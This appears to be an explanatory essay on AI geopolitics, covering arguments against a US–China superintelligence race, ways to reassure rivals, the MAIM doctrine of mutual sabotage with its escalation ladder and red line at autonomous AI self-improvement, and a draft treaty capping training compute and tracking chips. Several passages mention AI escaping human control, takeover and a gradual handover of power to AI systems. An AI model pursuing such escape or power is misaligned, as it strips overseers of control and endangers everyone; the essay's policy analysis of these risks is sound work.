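Two beliefs that racers hold may also be reasons not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

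1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Racers need this premise, because without it the race has no finish line. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, nobody runs a GDP race.

2. States are rational and put their survival first. This is why Americans who accept the first premise think the United States can't afford to lose.

3. China can reason the same way. If it expects to lose, it has as strong a reason to stop the American project as the United States has to finish it, and it might turn to sabotage or a preventive attack. The race therefore raises the risk of war between great powers.

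4. An AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed state could also overpower the people who built it. Racing leaves them less time to make sure that it won't, so the risk of losing control rises as well.

5. If the builders do keep control, whoever commands the system could use it against opponents at home. A race that Americans entered to protect liberal democracy could end by undermining it.

6. Each state should therefore prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which it wins the race.

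The last step changes the game the two states are playing. Racers usually assume the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs. The first two rows are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of the racers' view, and the last two show the trust dilemma by swapping the 3 and the 4.

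| Game and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, but treating them as real quantities illustrates how much trust the second game requires. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

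A small risk of disaster is enough to turn one game into the other. Suppose that winning alone is worth 4, that mutual restraint is safe and worth 3, and that a war or a loss of control is worth −16. Winning alone is then worth less than mutual restraint once the race carries more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Most people who worry about AI would put the risk higher than that, so I expect the dispute with racers to be more about trust than about the size of the danger.

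The third premise is the easiest to attack. If China puts survival first, it should also hesitate to attack a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, because an American counterstrike would be much more certain than defeat in the AI race. Specialists disagree widely about how likely a preventive war would be. But a race could also make war more likely indirectly. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

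Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two dangers to preventive war, AI takeover and misuse by whoever controls AGI: a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do what their users ask. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Because the five dangers rest on different assumptions, someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. Five independent risks of 3 per cent each would give about a 14 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

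Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a fair account of three replies from people who favour racing. One is that people will die during a delay whom AGI could have saved. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. A 6 per cent risk of killing 100 million people also amounts to 6 million deaths on average. On these invented figures, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by more than six percentage points.

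Another reply is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI also slows the work of making it safe. Amodei used to find this persuasive. He writes that studying 2023 models to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, and that slowing down to gain an extra year or two would now be very useful.

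Advocates of racing also point to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until a small lead becomes a huge one. This prospect makes coming first more valuable, but it also gives the country in second place more to fear. It is also hard to reconcile with a speed limit, because a leader that forbids runaway self-improvement gives up the most likely way to turn a lead of months into a decisive strategic advantage.

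The remaining argument for racing rests on the belief that China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that China is certain to and argue that American choices affect what it does. American policy documents may therefore encourage China to race, including the 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

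### Reassuring the states left behind

A leader that won't give up its lead could still try to convince rivals that it won't use that lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They use "restraint" to mean limiting how a country uses AI, so that it doesn't threaten another state's survival even if it could. They call an attack on another state's survival "trampling".

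Promises of this kind can lose credibility as power and intentions shift. A penalty that would hurt the United States today may be trivial to a country with superintelligence. Presidents also change, and people who never wanted dominance before may be tempted by it. A penalty makes a promise credible only if it exceeds what the most aggressive plausible American government would expect to gain by dominating its rivals.

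Just spending money to show good faith doesn't work, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack while it builds its AI. It would spend the same amount and break its word later. The measures in the table are more promising, though Patell and Guest find a weakness in each.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Why the rival might doubt it |
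|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials repeat their aims and learn what alarms the other side | Talk is cheap, and aims can change |
| Public promises | Breaking them damages the country's reputation | Voters may not care, and a dominant state may need few friends |
| Rules telling AI systems to respect sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help with an attack | Developers can't yet make models obey reliably, and could change the rules |
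| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | The AI would lack the skills for an attack | The chips may take years to develop, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
| More congressional control over first strikes | A president would find it harder to attack alone | A short or covert attack might escape the law |
| Assets held by a third party | The United States would lose them if it attacked | It might not miss them, or might seize them back |
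| Weapons that fire only in defence | They would be useless for a first strike | Engineers would have to teach a weapon to recognise aggression |

The effect of the congressional measure depends heavily on how it is drafted. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack on a nuclear arsenal might fall outside that definition because it could involve no service members and end within hours. Existing law also lets a president delay telling Congress about some covert operations, or tell only eight of its leaders.

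Holding assets abroad is more interesting, because the penalty doesn't depend on reputation. The United States could put a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But a leader following Amodei's advice would guard its chips and model weights closely, and would be unlikely to want them there. Verification causes a similar conflict, since rivals would want to inspect American AI systems and rule out secret data centres, while American labs would want to hide how their systems work.

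Patell and Guest think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would get a decisive strategic advantage, but they are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then trample China. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If several modest measures together halved the chance of China being trampled, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make waiting look better than war. The reassurance would also need to last only until China catches up.

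Some measures could backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons are close. A government also can't reassure rivals by pointing out that the most capable AI belongs to private companies, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

### The lead and the authority a state needs

The size of the capability lead a state or alliance needs depends on what it offers its rivals. A national project that offers them nothing has to be able to defeat them, including their nuclear forces. An alliance that offers a bargain needs its rivals to believe that they can't catch up, and has to stay ahead during the negotiations and any waiting periods it imposes on itself. A joint project can manage with a smaller lead if the important rivals want to join.

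A state has far more legitimacy than a company, but mostly only within its own borders. Congress can bind every American developer, which matters when they are only months apart and one defector could undermine the effort. Whether it will do so soon is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a political scientist whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. An alliance could extend common rules to its members. But neither Congress nor an alliance has the authority to close a laboratory in China, and promising to share the benefits doesn't give them that authority. China would have to agree, under pressure from a coalition that had spent years trying to keep it behind.

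## The case for mutual threats of sabotage

A country that is losing the AI race doesn't have to accept the leader's terms. It may be able to sabotage the leader's project before completion, even if it can't build the same system itself. If the leader can do the same to its rivals, every government has to expect that a bid for dominance will fail.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, whether or not there are rules for it. They also recommend that governments agree on rules, so that the threat is usually enough to deter rivals and any sabotage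 stays limited.

### Why a rival fears success as well as failure

Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American project is about to produce a superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, they could develop weapons that China can't match, and might even get around China's nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the system could be as deadly in China as in the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rival's survival is in danger either way. Progress on alignment would do little to reassure Chinese leaders, because a system that reliably obeys the American government is what would make American domination possible.

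The fear of domination depends on a large gap opening between the United States and China. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one will. When they wrote in April 2025, China was about six months behind and AI was improving gradually. China could also steal a finished model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible second strike.

A defender of MAIM agreed in the comments that the gap is what counts. If both sides were confident that it would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack, and stealing a model could even serve as mild sabotage, since it narrows the gap. But research might speed up. If the leader's research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

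### From espionage to missiles

An "escalation ladder" is a series of increasingly severe steps that a state can take during a confrontation. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues describe roughly five steps for stopping a rival's AI project.

| Step | Purpose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what the rival is building | Spies may also steal the technology |
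| Covert sabotage | Slow the project without admitting it | The rival may blame the wrong country |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupt the work and show resolve | The rival may treat it as an armed attack |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy the machines | War between nuclear-armed states |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten things the rival values besides AI | Nuclear war |

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds more severe possibilities, including the assassination of leading researchers. The most severe are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would disable electronics across much of the United States. He thinks the more severe steps are much less likely.

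Supporters of MAIM have proposed several ways to keep a confrontation from escalating. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want governments to tell each other which projects alarm them and how they would respond. They also want states to consent to inspections of some of their work. The original MAIM paper suggests building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also suggests that states learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

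The oddest suggestion is that states should leave their AI projects open to attack, because a frightened rival that can't hack a project has to choose between using missiles and giving in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as a weakness of the whole plan, because MAIM would depend on missile threats alone if labs became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. They consider relying only on missile threats dangerously unstable.

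### A red line at intelligence recursion

A red line is a stated or understood threshold that would bring a response if crossed. The main red line Hendrycks and colleagues propose is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. People now use AI to help with AI research, but in a recursion they would no longer direct it.

The paper's example starts with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. If its owner made 10,000 copies, the copies could in theory do a million years of one researcher's work in a year. In practice, they would have to share chips and wait for experiments to finish, so the paper also considers a much smaller overall gain. Even if progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

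Recursion is a natural place to draw the line because it could lead to both outcomes rivals fear. It might turn a small lead into a huge one, and it would reduce human oversight just as the systems were becoming harder to control. Hendrycks has argued that recursion would take months and need thousands of AIs, so other states could notice it and interfere.

Scientists proposed a similar line in 2024. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), they wanted to forbid any AI from improving itself or another AI unless people had explicitly approved the change and helped make it. But nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A company could have each new model signed off by an engineer who doesn't understand what changed, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell this apart from real supervision.

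### Disabling a project and punishing an attack

The name MAIM deliberately alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two arrangements work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence under MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Response | Devastating retaliation | Sabotage of the project |
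| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What must survive | Nuclear forces | The means of sabotage |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can verify a more stable arrangement |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action preemption, but sabotage is preventive if the dangerous system is still years away.

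In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War powers avoided direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, both sides must be able to strike first successfully and be ready to do so.

The mathematics in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why secure retaliation is so valuable. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of launching it. The attacker breaks even when the prize for success is worth

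V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*.

Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. To justify the strike, the prize must be worth about 122 if the chance of success is 90 per cent, and 9,100 if it is 10 per cent. Retaliatory forces that can survive an attack therefore make striking first very unattractive, especially when the expected damage is high.

The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI. A state that holds back does not reduce the chance of catastrophe if others continue, so in the paper's model the size of the potential disaster does not affect the decision to go ahead. MAIM is meant to provide a deterrent by making anyone who goes ahead likely to fail.

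Each side's nuclear arsenal still limits what the other can do. The saboteur has a reason to stay on the lower steps of escalation, and the victim has a reason not to respond too forcefully. The higher steps may also require nuclear weapons. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without them.

In the earlier formula for the risk of retaliation, *r* = *a* × *s* × *u*, MAIM does not reduce *s*, the chance that the victim's nuclear forces survive. Small, covert attacks are meant to keep *a* low by not appearing to threaten the victim's vital interests. But if these attacks don't stop the project, the saboteur has to give up or do something that raises *a*.

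### What a state loses by ignoring the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made the most basic objection in an earlier RAND commentary. A state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. If the losses are the same, the state might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *V* be the gain from finishing first and *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let *L* be whatever the state would lose through sabotage beyond what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. Continuing is worthwhile on average when

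(1 − *q*)*V* > *qL*, or *q* < *V*/(*V* + *L*).

If *V* is 100 and *L* is zero, sabotage removes the incentive to continue only if it is certain to work. If *L* is 5, it must have at least a 95 per cent chance of working, and if *L* is 50, at least a 67 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show that a threat that only takes away the prize has to be extremely reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals had tied their threats to recursion. If it instead fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other governments would have better evidence that it was seeking dominance.

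This answers the charge that MAIM would be useless, but mostly by giving up the claim that the threat will stop a determined state. Limiting the threat to recursion helps more. A state that complies can keep its ordinary AI industry, whereas an attack on its data centres could destroy much of that industry along with the forbidden project. *L* is then well above zero, and RAND's two losses are no longer equal.

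Sabotage may still be too unreliable to serve as a deterrent. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that most attacks would delay a project without ending it. If someone tampered with a model, its developers could return to an earlier version. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but both continue more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

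Abecassis also distinguishes denial, which makes an unwanted act likely to fail, from punishment, which harms the actor even if the act succeeds. Denial is often less escalatory because it doesn't require attacks on anything else. If denial is too weak, a state can add punishment, for instance by threatening assets unrelated to AI. That raises *L* in the calculation above, but it also gives the victim more reason to fight.

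### Whether the red line comes too late

Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to detect it and respond. Even if it took months, rivals that waited for it to begin would have little room for error. The step from software that writes code to software that runs AI research might be short, and so might the step from there to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

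Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. That would give rivals time to prepare an attack, particularly if they had started before the recursion did. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on forecasts of something that has never happened, and rivals would lose part of that time while their spies worked out what was happening.

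Another difficulty, besides speed, is that a state could approach the line gradually. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. A lab lets AI write its code, then choose some experiments, and later run most of them. One more automated task never looks like a reason for war. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up the development of its successors, the leading labs are somewhere on this path.

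Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines. They note that American power stations have not suffered a crippling cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how severe an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Delaney adds that it is unclear what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if there were no risk of a response.

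Proponents of mutual sabotage threats are right that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. But a gradual increase in automation gives the other side nothing as definite to react to as a jet crossing a border or a power cut. Vague threats may still discourage a sudden, obvious bid for dominance, but they are less likely to stop labs from moving towards one slowly.

Abecassis would put the line much earlier, perhaps at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Other states can observe these more easily and would have more time to respond. But governments would also have to give up some useful AI, and it is hard for a rival to use threats alone to make a country stop long before it has built anything dangerous.

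### Retaliation and blame

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including visible attacks, certainty about who launched them, and forces that survive to retaliate. They think AI deterrence lacks four of these features and may lack the other three. A saboteur could hide its identity or imitate another country's hackers, and a lab could rebuild what it lost.

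Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or attribution. Saboteurs act before a project succeeds, so their ability to sabotage it doesn't have to survive an attack by a superintelligence. And a lab that expects sabotage has a reason to stop, even if it doesn't know who would carry it out.

This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM isn't MAD, but it fits less well with their claim that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Suppose an American training run fails and no government claims responsibility. Officials in Washington might suspect a Chinese warning, a Russian attack or an engineer's mistake. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China for sabotage, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. An American response could therefore hit the wrong country. To send a clear warning, the saboteur has to reveal itself and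 risk retaliation.

The stronger part of Wildeford and Delaney's objection is that the victim might retaliate. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that an immediate risk of nuclear war is more frightening than the possibility of American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If they are right that this threat has protected the power grid, it could also protect American data centres from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

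Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the sequence, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent that MAIM happens as predicted.

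The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out effective attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That need not mean nuclear war, since the two countries could keep sabotaging each other, as they do in the tabletop exercises. But China would already have begun to escalate without getting what it wanted.

### Watching a rival's research

MAIM also requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this will be harder than its supporters expect. Satellites can find large data centres, and spies can count chips, but new algorithms, designs and ways of using data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior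 officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report, and from any of dozens of sites. The United States alone has at least a dozen labs working on the most capable models. Arnold thinks American labs are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, though American analysts can study the models that China publishes openly. Either government could also spread false information to make its own progress look slower.

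A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that planes and missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was stronger.

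False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence services were quite good at detection. Suppose 2 per cent of large projects are attempting a recursion, and the services detect 90 per cent of those but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of their warnings would be false.

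Spies who can measure a lab's progress can often steal its research too, so a government that discovers them may not believe they came only to check that nobody had crossed a red line. Better information can also increase the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because competitors cut back on safety.

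Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but say it makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are largely right, since Chinese leaders would worry about American labs even if nobody had published a theory of sabotage. The escalation ladder could also limit the harm from false alarms, because a mistaken cyberattack that slows a harmless project is much less serious than a mistaken missile strike.

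Still, a policy of acting early makes it more likely that a government will act on a mistake. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in the commentary he quotes. If each side expects the other to strike on suspicion of a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike sooner, a spiral that Arnold also describes.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to let others see more of their AI projects. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs the threat to gain that access, but it can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can already detect the crossing. This problem is easier to solve while labs have weak security, because states can get the first evidence through ordinary espionage. Governments therefore have a reason to start negotiating before labs improve their security.

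### Newer plans to protect AI projects

Later proposals have mostly tried to make sabotage harder. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", the reverse of MAIM, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres, keep up with the other's AI, and prepare society for accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

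Mazarr's case depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, threatening to bomb data centres would create a danger to solve a problem that may never appear. If he is wrong, well-protected labs would let the leading country complete its breakthrough with much less fear of interference, and a desperate rival would have few options short of missiles.

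The United States may move towards protection for more ordinary reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of American AI. The government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, but keep the details of its planning largely classified. This makes sense for a country that doesn't want foreign spies to steal its most valuable technology. But MAIM relies on theft and covert sabotage as alternatives to more violent attacks, so a policy that deters both would remove its least dangerous steps.

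A government also can't easily keep its labs vulnerable to Beijing and safe from everyone else. A weakness that lets Chinese intelligence interrupt a recursion might also let criminals steal the model. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might advise labs not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity. Governments would find that advice hard to accept after a serious theft.

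Hendrycks and Khoja's plan depends on their assertion that states can't trust rivals with superintelligence. Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could deliberately build that trust. A state could build trust and still make threats, because a threat to attack a recursion works better if the rival believes it will be left alone when it doesn't start one. Abecassis suggests combining threats with assurances and a share of AI's benefits.

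### A threat with an expiry date

To take part in MAIM, a state needs enough information to find a rival's project, some way to disable it, and nuclear forces or other means of discouraging a violent response. A country well behind in AI can have all three, so this route needs a smaller capability margin than trying to dominate everyone.

MAIM works only while no state has a large lead. A leader with much better AI could detect intruders, repair damage quickly and defend its data centres. As Mazarr points out, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to prevent the attack. The rivals therefore have to act while the danger is still uncertain, because by the time they have convincing proof that the leader is pulling away, they may no longer be able to stop it.

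The need to act early also weakens the case that sabotage is legitimate. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that other states may sabotage it in self-defence. That argument is most convincing when a recursion is under way and the danger is close, and much less so when the target is a chip factory that might contribute to a dangerous system years later. Setting the red line earlier makes violations easier to detect, but makes an attack harder to justify unless the target had agreed to the line beforehand.

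Even a good claim of self-defence wouldn't give the saboteurs authority to set rules for everyone. Two or three powerful governments would decide which AI projects to allow, and countries unable to make such threats would have little say. Those countries would face the same danger if a superintelligence escaped control, and some would suffer if the attempt to stop it led to nuclear war.

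## The case for a verified international agreement

An international agreement could set a red line in advance and provide inspectors, who could visit a suspicious AI project before anyone considered attacking it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted a full treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

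### Who joins first

The agreement would start with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Each government therefore needs the other to join first, and nearly every other country to join soon afterwards.

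They would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states and would act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, inspecting data centres and deciding which research is too dangerous. In an emergency its director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

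Normally, only countries that joined could keep buying AI chips. MIRI's governance team also suggests giving members time on the coalition's computers and helping poorer members with the costs. Members would ban AI services from outside the coalition, and researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

Taiwan's role in an agreement is awkward because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect those facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

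### Limits on computing power and research

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It measures groups of chips against Nvidia's H100 AI chip, so 16 "H100-equivalents" are any set of chips as fast as 16 H100s.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
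| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Owning a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about thirty models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can tell in advance how much training makes a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

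For a run in the middle band, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A university lab could do small experiments without inspectors, but anyone trying to break the ban in secret would need either a long time or many more chips.

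The draft also restricts research. It mainly targets methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but think a cap on computing power would soon fail without it.

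### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a third of the computing power each year. A cap that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP then becomes more generous every year, even though nobody has changed it. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows as much effective compute as

*C* × *g*ᵗ

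would have allowed at the start. With *g* = 3, that is nine times as much after two years. To keep the cap equally strict, the technical body would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Small clusters become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Once algorithms are 16 times as efficient, a single H100 can do what 16 could do when the treaty began.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
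|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 10.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 1.5 years |

The draft relies on the threefold rate, a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. The other two rates are hypothetical. The lower one shows what successful limits on research might achieve, and the higher one shows what happens if AI speeds up the research. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding it up, so the 2024 estimate may well be too low.

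Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump of that size could make the limits obsolete before the technical body knew about it.

Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments must control what people use finished models for, as well as the training of new ones. They concentrated on training because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. If Amodei is right, a treaty signed now would need at least some controls on use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists two possibilities: monitoring what people ask models to do, and allowing chips to run only approved models. Both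 are much more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training something new.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first need to find out where the chips are. Each country would declare its clusters, and inspectors would compare the declarations with several years of sales records. New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

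Older chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to locate large AI data centres from public sources. Epoch found facilities containing about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but could attribute 1.1 million only to China and 3.4 million only to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies and police with legal powers could do much better, but they would be looking for owners who were trying to hide.

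A cluster's size greatly affects how quickly it could reach the 10²⁴ cap. The table combines the draft's estimates of that time with its timetable for registering clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the cap | Target for registration | How easy to find |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
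| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |

(Article V gives countries 120 days to find every covered cluster, but the draft's own appendix allows two years for the smallest.)

The dangerous gap in detection covers clusters of about 100 to 10,000 chips. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the cap in less than two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to require fewer chips.

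### Inspecting data centres and checking what they run

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they can count its chips, install cameras and seal the equipment. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Under the draft agreement, a country would have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

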